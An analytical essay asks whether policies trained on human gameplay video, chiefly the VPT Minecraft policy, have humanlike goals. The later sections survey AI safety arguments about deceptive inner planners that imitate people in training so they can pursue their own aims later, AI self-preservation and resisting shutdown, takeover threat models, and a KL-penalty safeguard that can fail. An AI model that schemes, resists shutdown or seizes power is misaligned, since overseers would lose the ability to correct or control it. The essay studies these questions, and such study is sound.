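# Whether an AI That Behaves Like a Human Has Humanlike Goals: The Case of Policies Trained on Human Video

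## How a policy learns from human video, and what it would mean for it to have humanlike goals

Video pretraining trains a neural network to act by showing it many recordings of people acting. The result is a policy, a function that takes in what an agent observes (in a video game, the frames on the screen) and outputs what the agent does next (keypresses and mouse movements). Such a policy can look very human. One policy learned from videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather blocks, craft tools and fend off monsters. It chops down trees, hunts animals and searches villages for loot, and an onlooker would naturally say that it wants wood, food and treasure.

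That description may be wrong. A person hunts in the game because she wants to fill her hunger bar. A policy that has learned to reproduce such people's keypresses could have acquired a similar goal, but it might only have a good model of what people with that goal do, or a habit of clicking when an animal appears in the middle of the screen. These possibilities would be hard to tell apart in familiar situations, but they could lead to different behavior in unfamiliar ones, or when someone alters the policy's input or trains it further.

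Training a policy on human video builds on behavioral cloning, in which a developer records people performing a task, pairs each observation with the action the person took, and trains a network to give that action high probability. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning play in the shooter Quake, lists ALVINN, a 1988 network for steering a vehicle, as an early case. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, applied the technique to twelve video games, using a network that received the screen image and sent keystrokes. Cloning needs a record of the actions, but ordinary gameplay videos on the web show only the screen, not the keys the player pressed.

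### The VPT pipeline

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI got round this obstacle for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), and their method has been the usual point of reference for learning to play from web video ever since. Torabi, Warnell and Stone had combined the same two kinds of model in 2018, but their half-trained policy had to play in order to produce data for the other model, so a policy that explored badly could stall the whole process. Baker and colleagues split the work into separate stages and used tens of thousands of hours of video.

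The researchers began by paying contractors $20 an hour to play a modified copy of the game that logged every keypress and mouse movement. At first, they told the contractors only to play survival mode as they normally would. This gave them 1,962 hours of video with matching actions, from ordinary play and some sessions spent only gathering wood.

The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on those hours, a network that infers the action behind each frame of video. It receives 128 frames, about six seconds of play, and seeing what happened after an action as well as before it makes the task much easier. If a block breaks at the end of the clip, the model can infer that the player was holding down the left mouse button without any information about why the player wanted the block. On play kept out of training, the model got 90.6 percent of keypresses right and accounted for 97 percent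 of the variance in mouse movement. It was also about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the game's mechanics being far simpler than the behavior of the people who play it.

The inferred actions are still guesses. *Pixels to Keys* (2026), which studies the same inference in other games, lists some reasons they can be wrong: inertia keeps a camera moving after the player's hand has stopped, different keys can produce the same picture, and steering is barely visible when a car is driving against a wall.

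Baker and colleagues next searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They filtered out other game modes and footage with face cameras, channel logos and the like, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labeled every frame with an action. The search terms included "minecraft survival guide" and "minecraft survival for beginners", so many of the people the policy learned to imitate were filming tutorials and series for an audience. Calling the policy "humanlike" therefore means primarily that it resembles these people.

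The policy itself is a network of half a billion parameters, which made 30 passes through the labeled video in about nine days on 720 graphics processors. For a video of $T$ frames, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\mathrm{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the inverse dynamics model (IDM) assigned to that frame, and $\pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that action given the frames up to time $t$. Unlike the IDM, the policy does not receive later frames as input. Each frame adds a loss that grows as this probability shrinks. The loss is about 0.7 when the probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

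No goal appears in this formula, and no reward. Nothing in it refers to wood, tools, survival or success. Suppose that, after a certain run of frames $h$, players take action $a$ with frequency $p(a \mid h)$. The average cost there is

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid h)\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid h) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\theta})$$

where $H(p)$ measures how varied the players' own choices are, which training cannot change, and the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from theirs. The cost is lowest when the two sets of probabilities coincide. If 70 percent of players at a fork head for the village and 30 percent for the cave, the ideal policy under this objective heads for the village 70 percent of the time. A policy that always took the more profitable path would score worse.

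Two details of the training show how literally Baker and colleagues took the aim of matching a distribution. If half the players in some situation move forward and attack while the other half step left and drop an item, a network that predicts each key separately will sometimes produce a combination that nobody used, so they had the policy predict nearly all the keys jointly. Players also do nothing in 35 percent of frames, for reasons that include waiting for a furnace and fetching a glass of water, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between these reasons. An early version of the policy did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95 percent of the time, so the researchers cut idle frames from the data.

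A network can acquire a goal even if its training objective doesn't specify one. Players pursue aims, and a network may predict their keypresses better if it represents those aims in some way. Baker and colleagues write that cloning demands so much data partly because the model must "infer intent" from past frames alone. They are explaining the data requirements, but their point also gives a reason to expect some representation of human intentions in the network. It leaves open whether the policy has intentions of its own.

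### What the policy did before any further training

Baker and colleagues ran the policy in fresh survival worlds for an hour at a time and averaged the results over 2,500 episodes. It learned to chop down trees, which takes about three seconds of continuous hitting per log and is nearly impossible for an agent acting at random. It made logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, which takes a proficient player a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 consecutive actions. It also crossed uneven ground, swam, killed zombies at night, hunted wild animals, ate berries and mushrooms, made dyes from flowers, and found villages and took rare items from their chests. It even performed the pillar jump, in which a player rises on a column by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

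The policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. The policy also made some wooden sticks, but it got no further in the game's progression of tools until the researchers trained it on narrower data.

This gap is better evidence about skill than about goals. A long sequence of menu clicks fails if one of them goes astray, and cloned policies are prone to compounding error, in which a small slip produces a frame unlike those in the training videos and so makes another slip more likely. The contractors and the players in the videos were also different people. After seven passes through the web data, the policy's predictions of the contractors' actions began to get worse while its predictions on web video kept improving. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors played differently or that their footage looked different. Similarly, a network about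 a seventh as large fitted the web videos less well but crafted more. Baker and colleagues suspect that larger networks fit visual peculiarities of web footage, which would reduce crafting whatever goals the policy had, if any.

### Where the method stands now

*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) follows VPT most closely. An inverse dynamics model labels public videos, and the policy trains on these together with recorded play. The policy plays simple Roblox and old MS-DOS games at about the level of a novice, by the developers' informal judgment. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) scaled cloning to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Some players overlay a picture of their controller on their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up, and a vision model reads the inputs off that picture to produce the labels. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance, 2025) is less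 similar to VPT. It starts from a model already trained on images and text and adds over 20,000 hours of game trajectories, including sessions in which players thought aloud while software recorded their keys.

In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) independently tested three game agents trained by behavioral cloning on big-budget games outside their training. Each question compared an agent's actions with four candidate sequences, one of them correct. Chance was 25 percent, and an output that matched no candidate counted as wrong. NitroGen scored 22.0 percent, Open-P2P (a later model in the Pixels to Play line) 24.4 and JARVIS-VLA 28.1. The questions included a written instruction that NitroGen, which takes no text, could not use. JARVIS-VLA scored 54.2 percent on Minecraft, where it had trained, so these systems' humanlike play seems closely tied to the games they have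 seen.

### What would count as a goal

The word "goal" is useful here only if it has testable implications. An outcome counts as a system's goal if the system's actions depend on whether they bring it about. Such a system should take another route if the usual one is blocked, stop working for the outcome if it has already been supplied, and gradually stop taking an action that no longer leads to the outcome.

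If a Minecraft policy has the goal of keeping its hunger bar full, it should eat berries when no animals are nearby, hunt less when the bar is full, and stop hunting if an experimenter changes the game so that meat no longer fills the bar. The VPT policy hunted and ate berries, which is compatible with this goal. But the list of behaviors from Baker and colleagues does not relate hunting to hunger, so the policy could equally be hunting whenever a pig is near. The definition concerns only behavior and does not require feelings, consciousness, or a plan that anyone could write down.

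A policy's goal is humanlike if people in comparable situations pursue the same outcome and give it a similar weight against others. Suppose night is falling, a zombie is approaching, and an unopened chest lies in the other direction. A policy and a group of players might both value safety and loot but choose differently between them. The test is to stage such conflicts many times and compare how often the policy and the players make each choice. A policy could also pass for human while pursuing an outcome that no player cares about. For example, it might collect wood, as players do, but only for the sight of blocks breaking.

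An internalized goal is an outcome that the policy itself steers toward even when its situation or input changes or it meets obstacles. An aim that the policy only takes over from its input disappears when the input changes. A policy can have a goal and still change its behavior in response to some inputs, since people change their aims too, and someone asked to build a house will usually stop fishing. A fair test therefore varies things that would be irrelevant to anyone who really had the goal, such as a watermark in the corner or a few minutes of earlier footage from a player with other habits. The range of changes the goal has to survive should be set beforehand. Internalization is then a matter of degree, and "the policy wants wood" becomes a claim about how far one can alter the circumstances before the policy stops pursuing wood.

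### Three hypotheses about a humanlike policy

According to the predictor hypothesis, the policy models what a human would do here, and its apparent goals are whatever it infers the human's goals to be. In symbols, with $h$ for the frames so far and $g$ for the aims a player might have,

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\, P(a \mid h, g)$$

The hypothesis is that the policy's network does something like weighing the possible aims in light of what has happened and acting as a person with those aims would. Any distribution over human actions can be written in this form, so the formula alone is no evidence that the network computes it. Video frames leave a good deal of room for such inference. When Wang and colleagues asked four general-purpose models which of four actions a player was performing, the models were right 44.5 percent of the time from frames alone and 58.6 percent when they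 also had a short description of the operation. A predictor without such help must often spread its probability over several aims. If the hypothesis is right, one would also expect the policy to change its behavior when given words about what the player intends, and a version of VPT that Baker and colleagues trained on captions was weakly steerable.

On the internalized-goal hypothesis, training has given the policy stable goals of its own that resemble human ones. The policy favors actions that make some outcome $G$ more likely, and $G$ is fixed in the weights. It uses earlier frames only as information about the world, such as where the trees are and what is in the inventory. Much of the difference between the two hypotheses is that a predictor also uses those frames to infer who is playing and what that person is trying to do.

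On the cue-response hypothesis, the policy has learned links between visible cues and actions, and has neither a model of human aims nor goals of its own. Cloning is known to produce such links. Yue and colleagues found that their network could copy its previous action instead of attending to the screen, because players hold keys down for many frames in a row. It scored well on recorded play but played poorly until they hid past actions from it. *Game-TARS* reports that over 90 percent of the actions in its long recordings repeat the one before, so copying the previous action would usually be correct. VPT's policy receives only frames, so it could not take this shortcut in the same form, but the frames contain enough cues for it to learn other links of this kind.

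Suppose a policy starts in a new world with an empty inventory and a tree straight ahead. It walks up and hits the trunk until a log drops. It may do this because it predicts what a human player would do, and new players nearly always begin with wood. It may instead have an internalized goal of getting wood, or it may have learned to hold the mouse button when a trunk is in the middle of the screen. The keypresses would be the same in all three cases for the full three seconds, so no amount of such footage would separate the hypotheses.

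An experimenter could then change the game so that trunks still break but drop nothing, and place a pile of logs on open ground a few steps away. The frames leading up to this moment would come from a player who has walked past trees for several minutes without gathering anything. The policy with an internalized goal of getting wood should go to the logs, because that is where the wood is, regardless of what the player was doing before. The predictor should most likely keep walking. The cue-response policy should hit the next trunk that fills the middle of the screen, get nothing, and do the same at the one after.

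Both changes are necessary. With barren trunks alone, the predictor would also go to the heap, because a person who wanted wood would. With the strolling footage alone, the cue-response policy and the policy with the internalized goal would both go to a tree.

Even then, the result would need careful interpretation. A policy that strolls on might be predicting what a stroller would do, continuing whatever motion the last frames show out of habit, or pursuing some other goal it has internalized, such as exploring. It may also behave erratically around barren trees because the videos contain none. A single policy could also work in different ways for different behaviors. The same network could produce pillar jumping through a chain of cues and responses, but choose between village and cave based on a guess about the player.

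A system's design also limits which hypotheses are plausible. NitroGen acts on a single frame, and Magne and colleagues describe it as a fast-reacting model that cannot plan over long horizons. Strolling footage would make no difference to it, because it never receives the earlier frames. It would have to infer a player's aims from one picture, which makes the predictor hypothesis less plausible and cue-response the natural first guess. All three hypotheses remain plausible for VPT's policy, which has a memory of earlier frames.

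## The arguments for and against inferring goals from resemblance

Most of the debate about whether an imitator shares the goals of the people it imitates concerns language models, which learn to predict the next word of text that people have written. Baker and colleagues trained the VPT policy with the same form of loss, with keypresses and mouse movements in place of words, so arguments that depend only on the loss apply to both. But a page of text often names the speaker and states what she wants, whereas the VPT policy receives only frames of Minecraft. An argument about language models that relies on this information may therefore not apply to the VPT policy.

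### A predictor does not need the goals it predicts

The first argument for the predictor hypothesis is that the loss scores each prediction on its own, regardless of what happens later in the game. During this stage, the VPT policy only received recordings and did not play, so training could not favor it for bringing about one outcome rather than another.

A predictor can also, in principle, model people with any goal and any degree of skill. If the recordings include one player who builds castles and another who burns them down, a good predictor has to handle both, and favoring castles would make it less accurate. Similarly, the best possible predictor of a beginner would make the beginner's mistakes. On this view, there is no more reason to attribute the goal of building castles to the predictor than the goal of burning them down.

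Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the idea for chatbots, drawing on earlier online writing that described language models as simulators. They distinguish the simulator, which is the trained network together with the software that draws words from its predictions, from the characters that appear when it runs. They argue that a character can seem to have beliefs and goals, but that the simulator has none of its own. On their view, a user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats has not exposed its true nature, because "it is role-play all the way down". They are writing about networks that had no further training after learning to predict text. The VPT policy had likewise received no further training when it chopped trees and searched villages.

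They illustrate the claim with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A person would settle on an object at the start, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well, because it never settled on one.

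An experimenter could run a similar test on a game policy by saving the game and the network's memory at a fork in the path, then letting the policy continue from there many times. If it goes to the village on some runs and the cave on others, it had not settled on either at the fork. This would be weaker evidence than in the chatbot's case, because a person who wants loot might not care whether she finds it in a village or a cave, and nobody can rewind her to see if she would choose the same way twice. The replay would count against an internalized goal only if the broader aim also changed, so that the policy looked for loot on some runs and ignored it on others.

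Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play affects the world, for example because the chatbot can send email, the difference between merely playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". A policy that controls a game or a robot is always in this position, because all it does is act. For someone standing next to the robot, it would hardly matter whether the arm swings because the network has a goal or because it predicts what a person with that goal would do. The difference does matter for what the robot does next, since a predictor's apparent goal should change when its input points to a different person.

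Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, distinguish imitating people from predicting them. They see no reason to think a pure imitator would exceed the abilities of the people it copies. A predictor might, because its input could imply a person more capable than anyone in its training data, and it would then predict what that person would do. Either way, the output stays within what some conceivable human could produce. The same reasoning should apply to goals. If the VPT policy is a predictor in this sense, frames that imply an unusual player should bring out unusual aims, and its resemblance to the players in its videos shows only how it responds to ordinary frames. However, implying an unusual player is much harder with frames than with words, so there is less room for this in a game policy than in a language model.

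The predictor hypothesis is weakest where the people in the data all want the same thing. If nearly every player who produces the frames $h$ has the same aim $g^*$, the predictor's sum over possible aims is approximately equal to a single term, $P(a \mid h, g^*)$, which doesn't require inferring the player's aim. If the approximation holds throughout the training data, a network can predict just as well by building in $g^*$ without learning to infer aims. The predictor hypothesis and the internalized-goal hypothesis are then nearly equivalent. The opening minutes of a Minecraft world are close to this case, because players nearly always start by collecting wood. Later, some players build, some explore and some look for monsters, so a network predicts better if it can tell them apart. The predictor hypothesis is therefore more plausible for what the VPT policy does after it has tools than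 for its tree chopping.

### Predicting people may pass on their aims

One can accept all of this about the loss and still think that imitators inherit human goals. The argument is that predicting people well requires a model of what they want, and that a network with such a model may come to use it to guide its own actions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a network needs some model of what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues argue that later training will tend to adapt the network's existing model of how agents pursue goals, because that is simpler than building another from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different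 vertebrates.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah published their theory on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, and it concerns how such chatbots come about. While a network learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and this selects and refines one character, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a user's message and $y$ the reply in the example, one can write the idea as

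$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Training a chatbot on a reply that a malicious person would be much more likely to give than a kind person makes the chatbot give more weight to malicious characters. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a chatbot on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. They think the evidence doesn't fully support the strictest version of the idea, in which further training only reweights characters.

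Part of the evidence from Marks and colleagues is humanlike behavior that nobody seems to have trained for. A Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. In another case, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in the chatbot's training encouraged this goal. They think the network was choosing a plausible secret for an AI character.

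These examples show how characters from the training text can shape what a chatbot writes, but they also show the risk of inferring goals from resemblance. The vending model's blazer did not exist. The paperclip goal appeared because someone had written the start of a sentence that needed a secret goal to complete it, and the reply that followed was benign.

The theory is hard to refute, because Marks and colleagues attribute many unhumanlike errors to the network's limited ability to portray its character. When a chatbot claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, it may be simulating a competent assistant badly. Similarly, the VPT policy crafted far less than the contractors did, perhaps because it models players who want tools but lacks the skill to carry out their plans. Without an independent measure of what a network can do, one could defend almost any claim about humanlike intentions this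 way.

#### Agency apart from the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behavior. On one extreme view, the network itself is an agent with alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. On the opposite view, the network runs the character as an operating system or a physics engine would, and any goals are the character's. Between these, they describe a simple "router" that training has shaped to choose among characters. For example, if developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though no character in it cares about it.

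One experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the tasks the model most prefers. Tails meant writing a script to release toxic chemicals into a city's water supply, one of the tasks it least prefers. The message stopped just before the user reported the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants of the prompt, it systematically favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the network Anthropic had trained it from, which had only learned to predict text, typically gave each outcome a probability of about half.

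The model was writing the user's words, so a preference of the Assistant's had appeared in text that the Assistant was not writing. This counts against the view that a chatbot is still purely a predictor after further training, but it does not show that an alien agent is behind the character. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or that the network may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. They don't think their observations settle the matter, and they describe their discussion of agency as informal.

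#### Does the argument work without a named character?

The theory applies only partly to the VPT policy, because it concerns chatbots that developers have trained on dialogue. One reason Marks and colleagues give for expecting humanlike characters is that a human could plausibly behave in the ways developers train for. They contrast this with training a model to output text that decodes into the motions of robotic arms. They also suggest that chatbots could become less like human characters if developers trained them to handle data from senses people lack, such as industrial sensors, or to operate equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Keypresses recorded from human players are clearly behavior a human could produce. This is less clear of motor commands for a robot whose body differs from a person's, so the theory gives weaker grounds for expecting human aims there.

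A language model also writes every character's lines and the events around them, so it is natural to distinguish the network from any one character. The VPT policy outputs only one player's actions, and the game supplies everything else. Its output contains no coin flips or other characters' speech where a preference could show up outside the role. An experimenter who suspected that the policy had aims apart from those of the player it was predicting could not repeat the coin-flip test on it.

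Before any training beyond pretraining, the theory favors the predictor hypothesis. Marks and colleagues accept the usual view that a network that has only learned to predict text has no agency of its own. If the same holds for video, the pretrained policy would only predict what players do, and later training might select humanlike goals and make them stable.

Self-preservation is the inherited goal that causes the most concern, since an AI that resists being switched off is hard to correct. Minecraft players flee from monsters and eat when they are hungry, so a policy that predicts them well will tend to keep its character alive. But the videos contain no player whose survival depends on the network continuing to run. The policy would have to extend the habit of protecting its character to protecting its own weights, which it has never observed. A language model could make a similar leap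 much more easily, because it has learned from stories in which people fear death and machines resist being shut down, and its developers train it to produce the words of an AI. Self-preservation in chatbots would therefore be weak evidence that video-trained policies have inherited the same drive.

### Motives that only look human

A network could learn to predict human behavior without acquiring human motives, just as a goalkeeper can predict a striker's shots without wanting them to go in. The motives it did acquire might be unlike anyone's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will happen in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. Present methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behavior in training.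 The world such an AI most wants will be worthless to humans. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and get what it wants, so the world would end up worthless.

Training selects for behavior, and many different inner drives could produce the same humanlike behavior in training. For the VPT policy, a drive toward tree trunks in the middle of the screen would work nearly as well in training as a desire for wood.

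Carlsmith is not convinced that AI motives will be so strange. Natural selection could not aim humans directly at spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. But a language model must understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness early on to predict text, so its motives can form around those concepts. He grants that one can understand a concept without caring about it, and he still thinks it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives.

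His reply is weaker for a policy trained on silent video. The VPT policy is trained without words, and it doesn't obviously need the concept of honesty to predict where a player will dig, though it may need something like "food" or "danger". If human concepts make human motives more likely, a game policy has less of this advantage than a chatbot. Similarly, a robot trained on kitchen footage might learn a lot about cups but little about why someone is setting the table.

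#### Krueger's argument about slightly wrong planners

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that even a close copy of a human planner could go wrong. People choose actions partly by planning, so a flexible network that learns to imitate their choices should learn something like their planning process, though probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, while the network learns to plan with no time limit. Such a system would pursue humanlike ends over a much longer time, and it might seek power or resources in ways that people do not.

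A made-up case from Minecraft shows why the error could go unnoticed. Suppose that planting a tree farm costs a player $c = 20$ minutes and saves her $s = 5$ minutes of wood gathering in each later hour of play. A player who plans $H$ hours ahead should plant it if

$$sH > c$$

which means if she looks more than four hours ahead. A player who expects to stop after two hours will not bother. A policy that has learned her way of planning but with a ten-hour horizon will plant the farm. If the tool in question is instead an axe that takes two minutes to make and saves the same five minutes an hour, both of them will make it. Recordings that contain only choices like the axe cannot reveal that the policy's horizon is wrong.

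Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is and lists some reasons it might not arise. People may base their decisions on context that the imitator lacks, so what it learns could look very different from human planning. The VPT policy certainly lacks some of this context, since players remember earlier sessions and know what they promised their viewers. Small mistakes in copying might also be harmless, and developers could choose a type of network that is unable to plan. NitroGen is already close to this because its input is a single frame. Krueger's concern applies more strongly to policies with long memories that learn from people doing long tasks.

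### The case that imitators are safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) responds to six arguments, including Krueger's, that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few of the people who might do so would accept human extinction. An AI that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will likely be a good one.

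They argue against Krueger that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. A predictor has to account for all its data, and it would be clumsy to do so by assuming that people plan like humans except in a few contexts, where they plan perfectly. If a small change to the network's model of people would improve its predictions, training will tend to make that change.

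How well this works depends on what the recordings contain. In the tree-farm example, every video in which a player with plenty of saplings ignores the chance to plant them is evidence against the ten-hour horizon, and enough such videos should lead training to correct the error. If no video presents the choice, training has nothing to correct the error with. Cohen and Hutter have a strong argument against the extreme case, because taking over to get wood is unlike anything people do. But in the moderate case, where a policy's horizon is a few hours too long, the error could survive in any domain with little data.

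Cohen and Hutter also address an argument that Yudkowsky made in 2023. If a network can simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal, then some part of the network has that ability, and that part may find that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of the world as inputs, and returns a plan. The plan has no effect until something carries it out. In a game policy, little separates the plan from its execution, because the software sends the network's output straight to the game. But the policy executes the plan that the network attributes to the player, so the risk is that this attribution is wrong, as Krueger also argues.

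Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, in which a planner inside the network has its own goal and imitates people during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. They reply that a part that only approves the imitation does no useful work, and that training would weaken it or replace it with something that always approves. They express less confidence here because the argument depends on how the network is built.

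Their reply also bears on the internalized-goal hypothesis. It suggests that training does not preserve a goal that never helps to predict what people do. But training would tend to preserve a built-in pull toward wood, because that pull would improve predictions of nearly every new player. Strange drives, such as a preference for brown textures that usually leads to trees, could persist in the same way if they matched what players did closely enough.

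Cohen and Hutter rely on an accurate imitator staying accurate when the stakes change. No human has taken over the world, but no human has been able to, so history gives little evidence of what people would do if they could. An imitator that is more capable than any person, or that runs as thousands of copies, would be in a situation that none of its demonstrators faced. One can reply that imitators are unlikely to acquire that much power suddenly, but this is a claim about the world they would operate in and has little to do with how well they imitate.

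Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there is an upper limit on how likely it becomes when the imitator acts instead. The imitator can ask the demonstrator for help, which it does less often as it learns. The VPT policy learned from recordings and could not ask for help, so this guarantee does not cover it.

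The safety case may also fail after further training on a reward. Developers commonly try to keep such training safe by penalizing a system for straying too far from the behavior of a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard is no longer reliable for an advanced system when the trusted policy is only a predictive model of someone trustworthy. This matters for video pretraining because developers often start reward training from an imitator.

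Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, they have not shown that imitators have humanlike goals, because they argue directly from behavior. An imitator could be safe because it has human aims, because it has no aims and only predicts, or because it has strange aims that never lead it far from what people do.

### Safe motives without humanlike ones

Carlsmith makes this separation explicit in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, in which he accepts for the sake of argument that AI motives may be alien. He argues that if an AI were built to run the world according to its own long-term aims, small errors in those aims could be disastrous, but he does not think anyone should build such a system. For an AI that follows instructions, what matters is that it rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. This motive applies to the action itself, just as an honest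 person refuses to lie now even if one lie would prevent five later. The concepts behind the refusal could be quite unlike ours, as long as the AI refuses whenever it needs to.

He draws an analogy with image classifiers, networks that label pictures. Some of them make mistakes no human would make on pictures altered to fool them, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI's motives might be strange on some inputs and still produce safe behavior on the inputs the AI actually gets.

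Carlsmith acknowledges that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case. He also calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs turning down opportunities for power when they are smarter than people and have alien drives, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work.

The argument is about AIs that developers have trained to follow some instructions and refuse others. The basic VPT policy has no such training. It avoids an action only to the extent that players avoid it, and it has no separate motive that would apply in situations the players' example doesn't cover. For a household robot cloned from video, people's reluctance to put a knife near a child would appear only as the rarity of such movements in the footage. Whether the robot would hold back in an unfamiliar kitchen depends on why it avoids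 such movements, so the nature of its goals still matters even to someone who cares only about safety.

### Is a goal anything more than a pattern of behavior?

Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe the high-level behavior of the whole system. He gives little weight to whether the mechanism resembles a person's, since human behavior also comes from a tangle of mechanisms. For him, being human-like effectively means generalizing well to new inputs.

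This is close to a view that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended for decades. One can predict what a chess computer will do by assuming that it wants to win and picks sensible moves, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. On his account, if the strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of a system's behavior, then the system really has those goals, and no further fact about its mechanism could show them to be fake.

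On Dennett's view, a system's goals depend on its whole pattern of behavior, including what it would do in situations that have not come up, so resemblance in familiar situations does not settle what its goals are. A policy that chops trees in ordinary worlds but keeps hitting barren trunks while a pile of logs lies nearby does not have the pattern of something that wants wood. His view also makes the three hypotheses harder to distinguish, because it implies that a predictor and a policy with an internalized goal have the same goals if they would behave identically under every input and obstacle.

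Ned Block, another philosopher, objected in 1981 that two systems can behave alike and still work so differently that only one of them has a mind. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and answers each remark by looking up a suitable reply. It would talk like an intelligent person until it reached that length, but all the intelligence would be that of the people who wrote the table. A Minecraft equivalent would list, for every possible series of frames, the keys that a wood-loving player would press. A program using this table would go to the log pile and pass any other behavioral test, but Block's objection implies that it would want nothing.

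Nobody could build such a table, because with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, one second of play allows $10^{20}$ different sequences. The VPT policy also cannot be such a table, since it played in new worlds where nearly every long series of frames was new to it. A defender of Dennett can add that anything small enough to exist and flexible enough to pass every test would have to contain something that deserves to be called a goal.

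Block's point matters more in practice on a smaller scale. Two policies can behave the same in every situation tested and still work differently. One might infer what the player is trying to do, while the other relies on a long list of learned cues. In a real network, the difference will probably show up eventually, when the cues appear without the thing they usually signal. A follower of Dennett and a follower of Block would therefore start by running the same tests on the VPT policy. If it passed them all, Dennett's follower would accept that it wanted wood, while Block's would still ask how it produced the behavior.

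## What observed behavior alone can show

Followers of Dennett and of Block would both begin by watching the policy act. The easiest way is to show people videos of it playing and ask whether the player is human.

### Ratings of human-likeness

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in a large 3D video game. Seven people recorded themselves crossing the map to a marked container, which could be in any of 16 places. The researchers also trained two agents on this task by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its behavior to earn more of a numerical reward. Both earned reward mainly for approaching and reaching the container. The symbolic agent received only a few numbers, such as the distance and angle to the container, while the hybrid agent also received a coarse picture of how far away the surrounding surfaces were.

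Devlin and colleagues ran two studies with 30 judges each. Every judge watched ten pairs of videos and answered the question "Which video is more likely to be human?" Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed two agents, one hybrid and one symbolic. Judges picked out the person 84 percent of the time against the hybrid agent and 77 percent against the symbolic one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Between the two agents, judges chose the hybrid 78 percent of the time in one study and 62 percent in the other. The researchers had matched the agents' videos across the two studies, so they suspect that the other pairs a judge had seen may have affected the answer.

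These ratings had little to do with goals. The people and the agents were all heading for the same container, and the agents reliably reached it, but judges could usually tell them apart. The two agents had also trained on the same reward, but differences in their inputs and in how their networks processed them were enough to make one look more human than the other.

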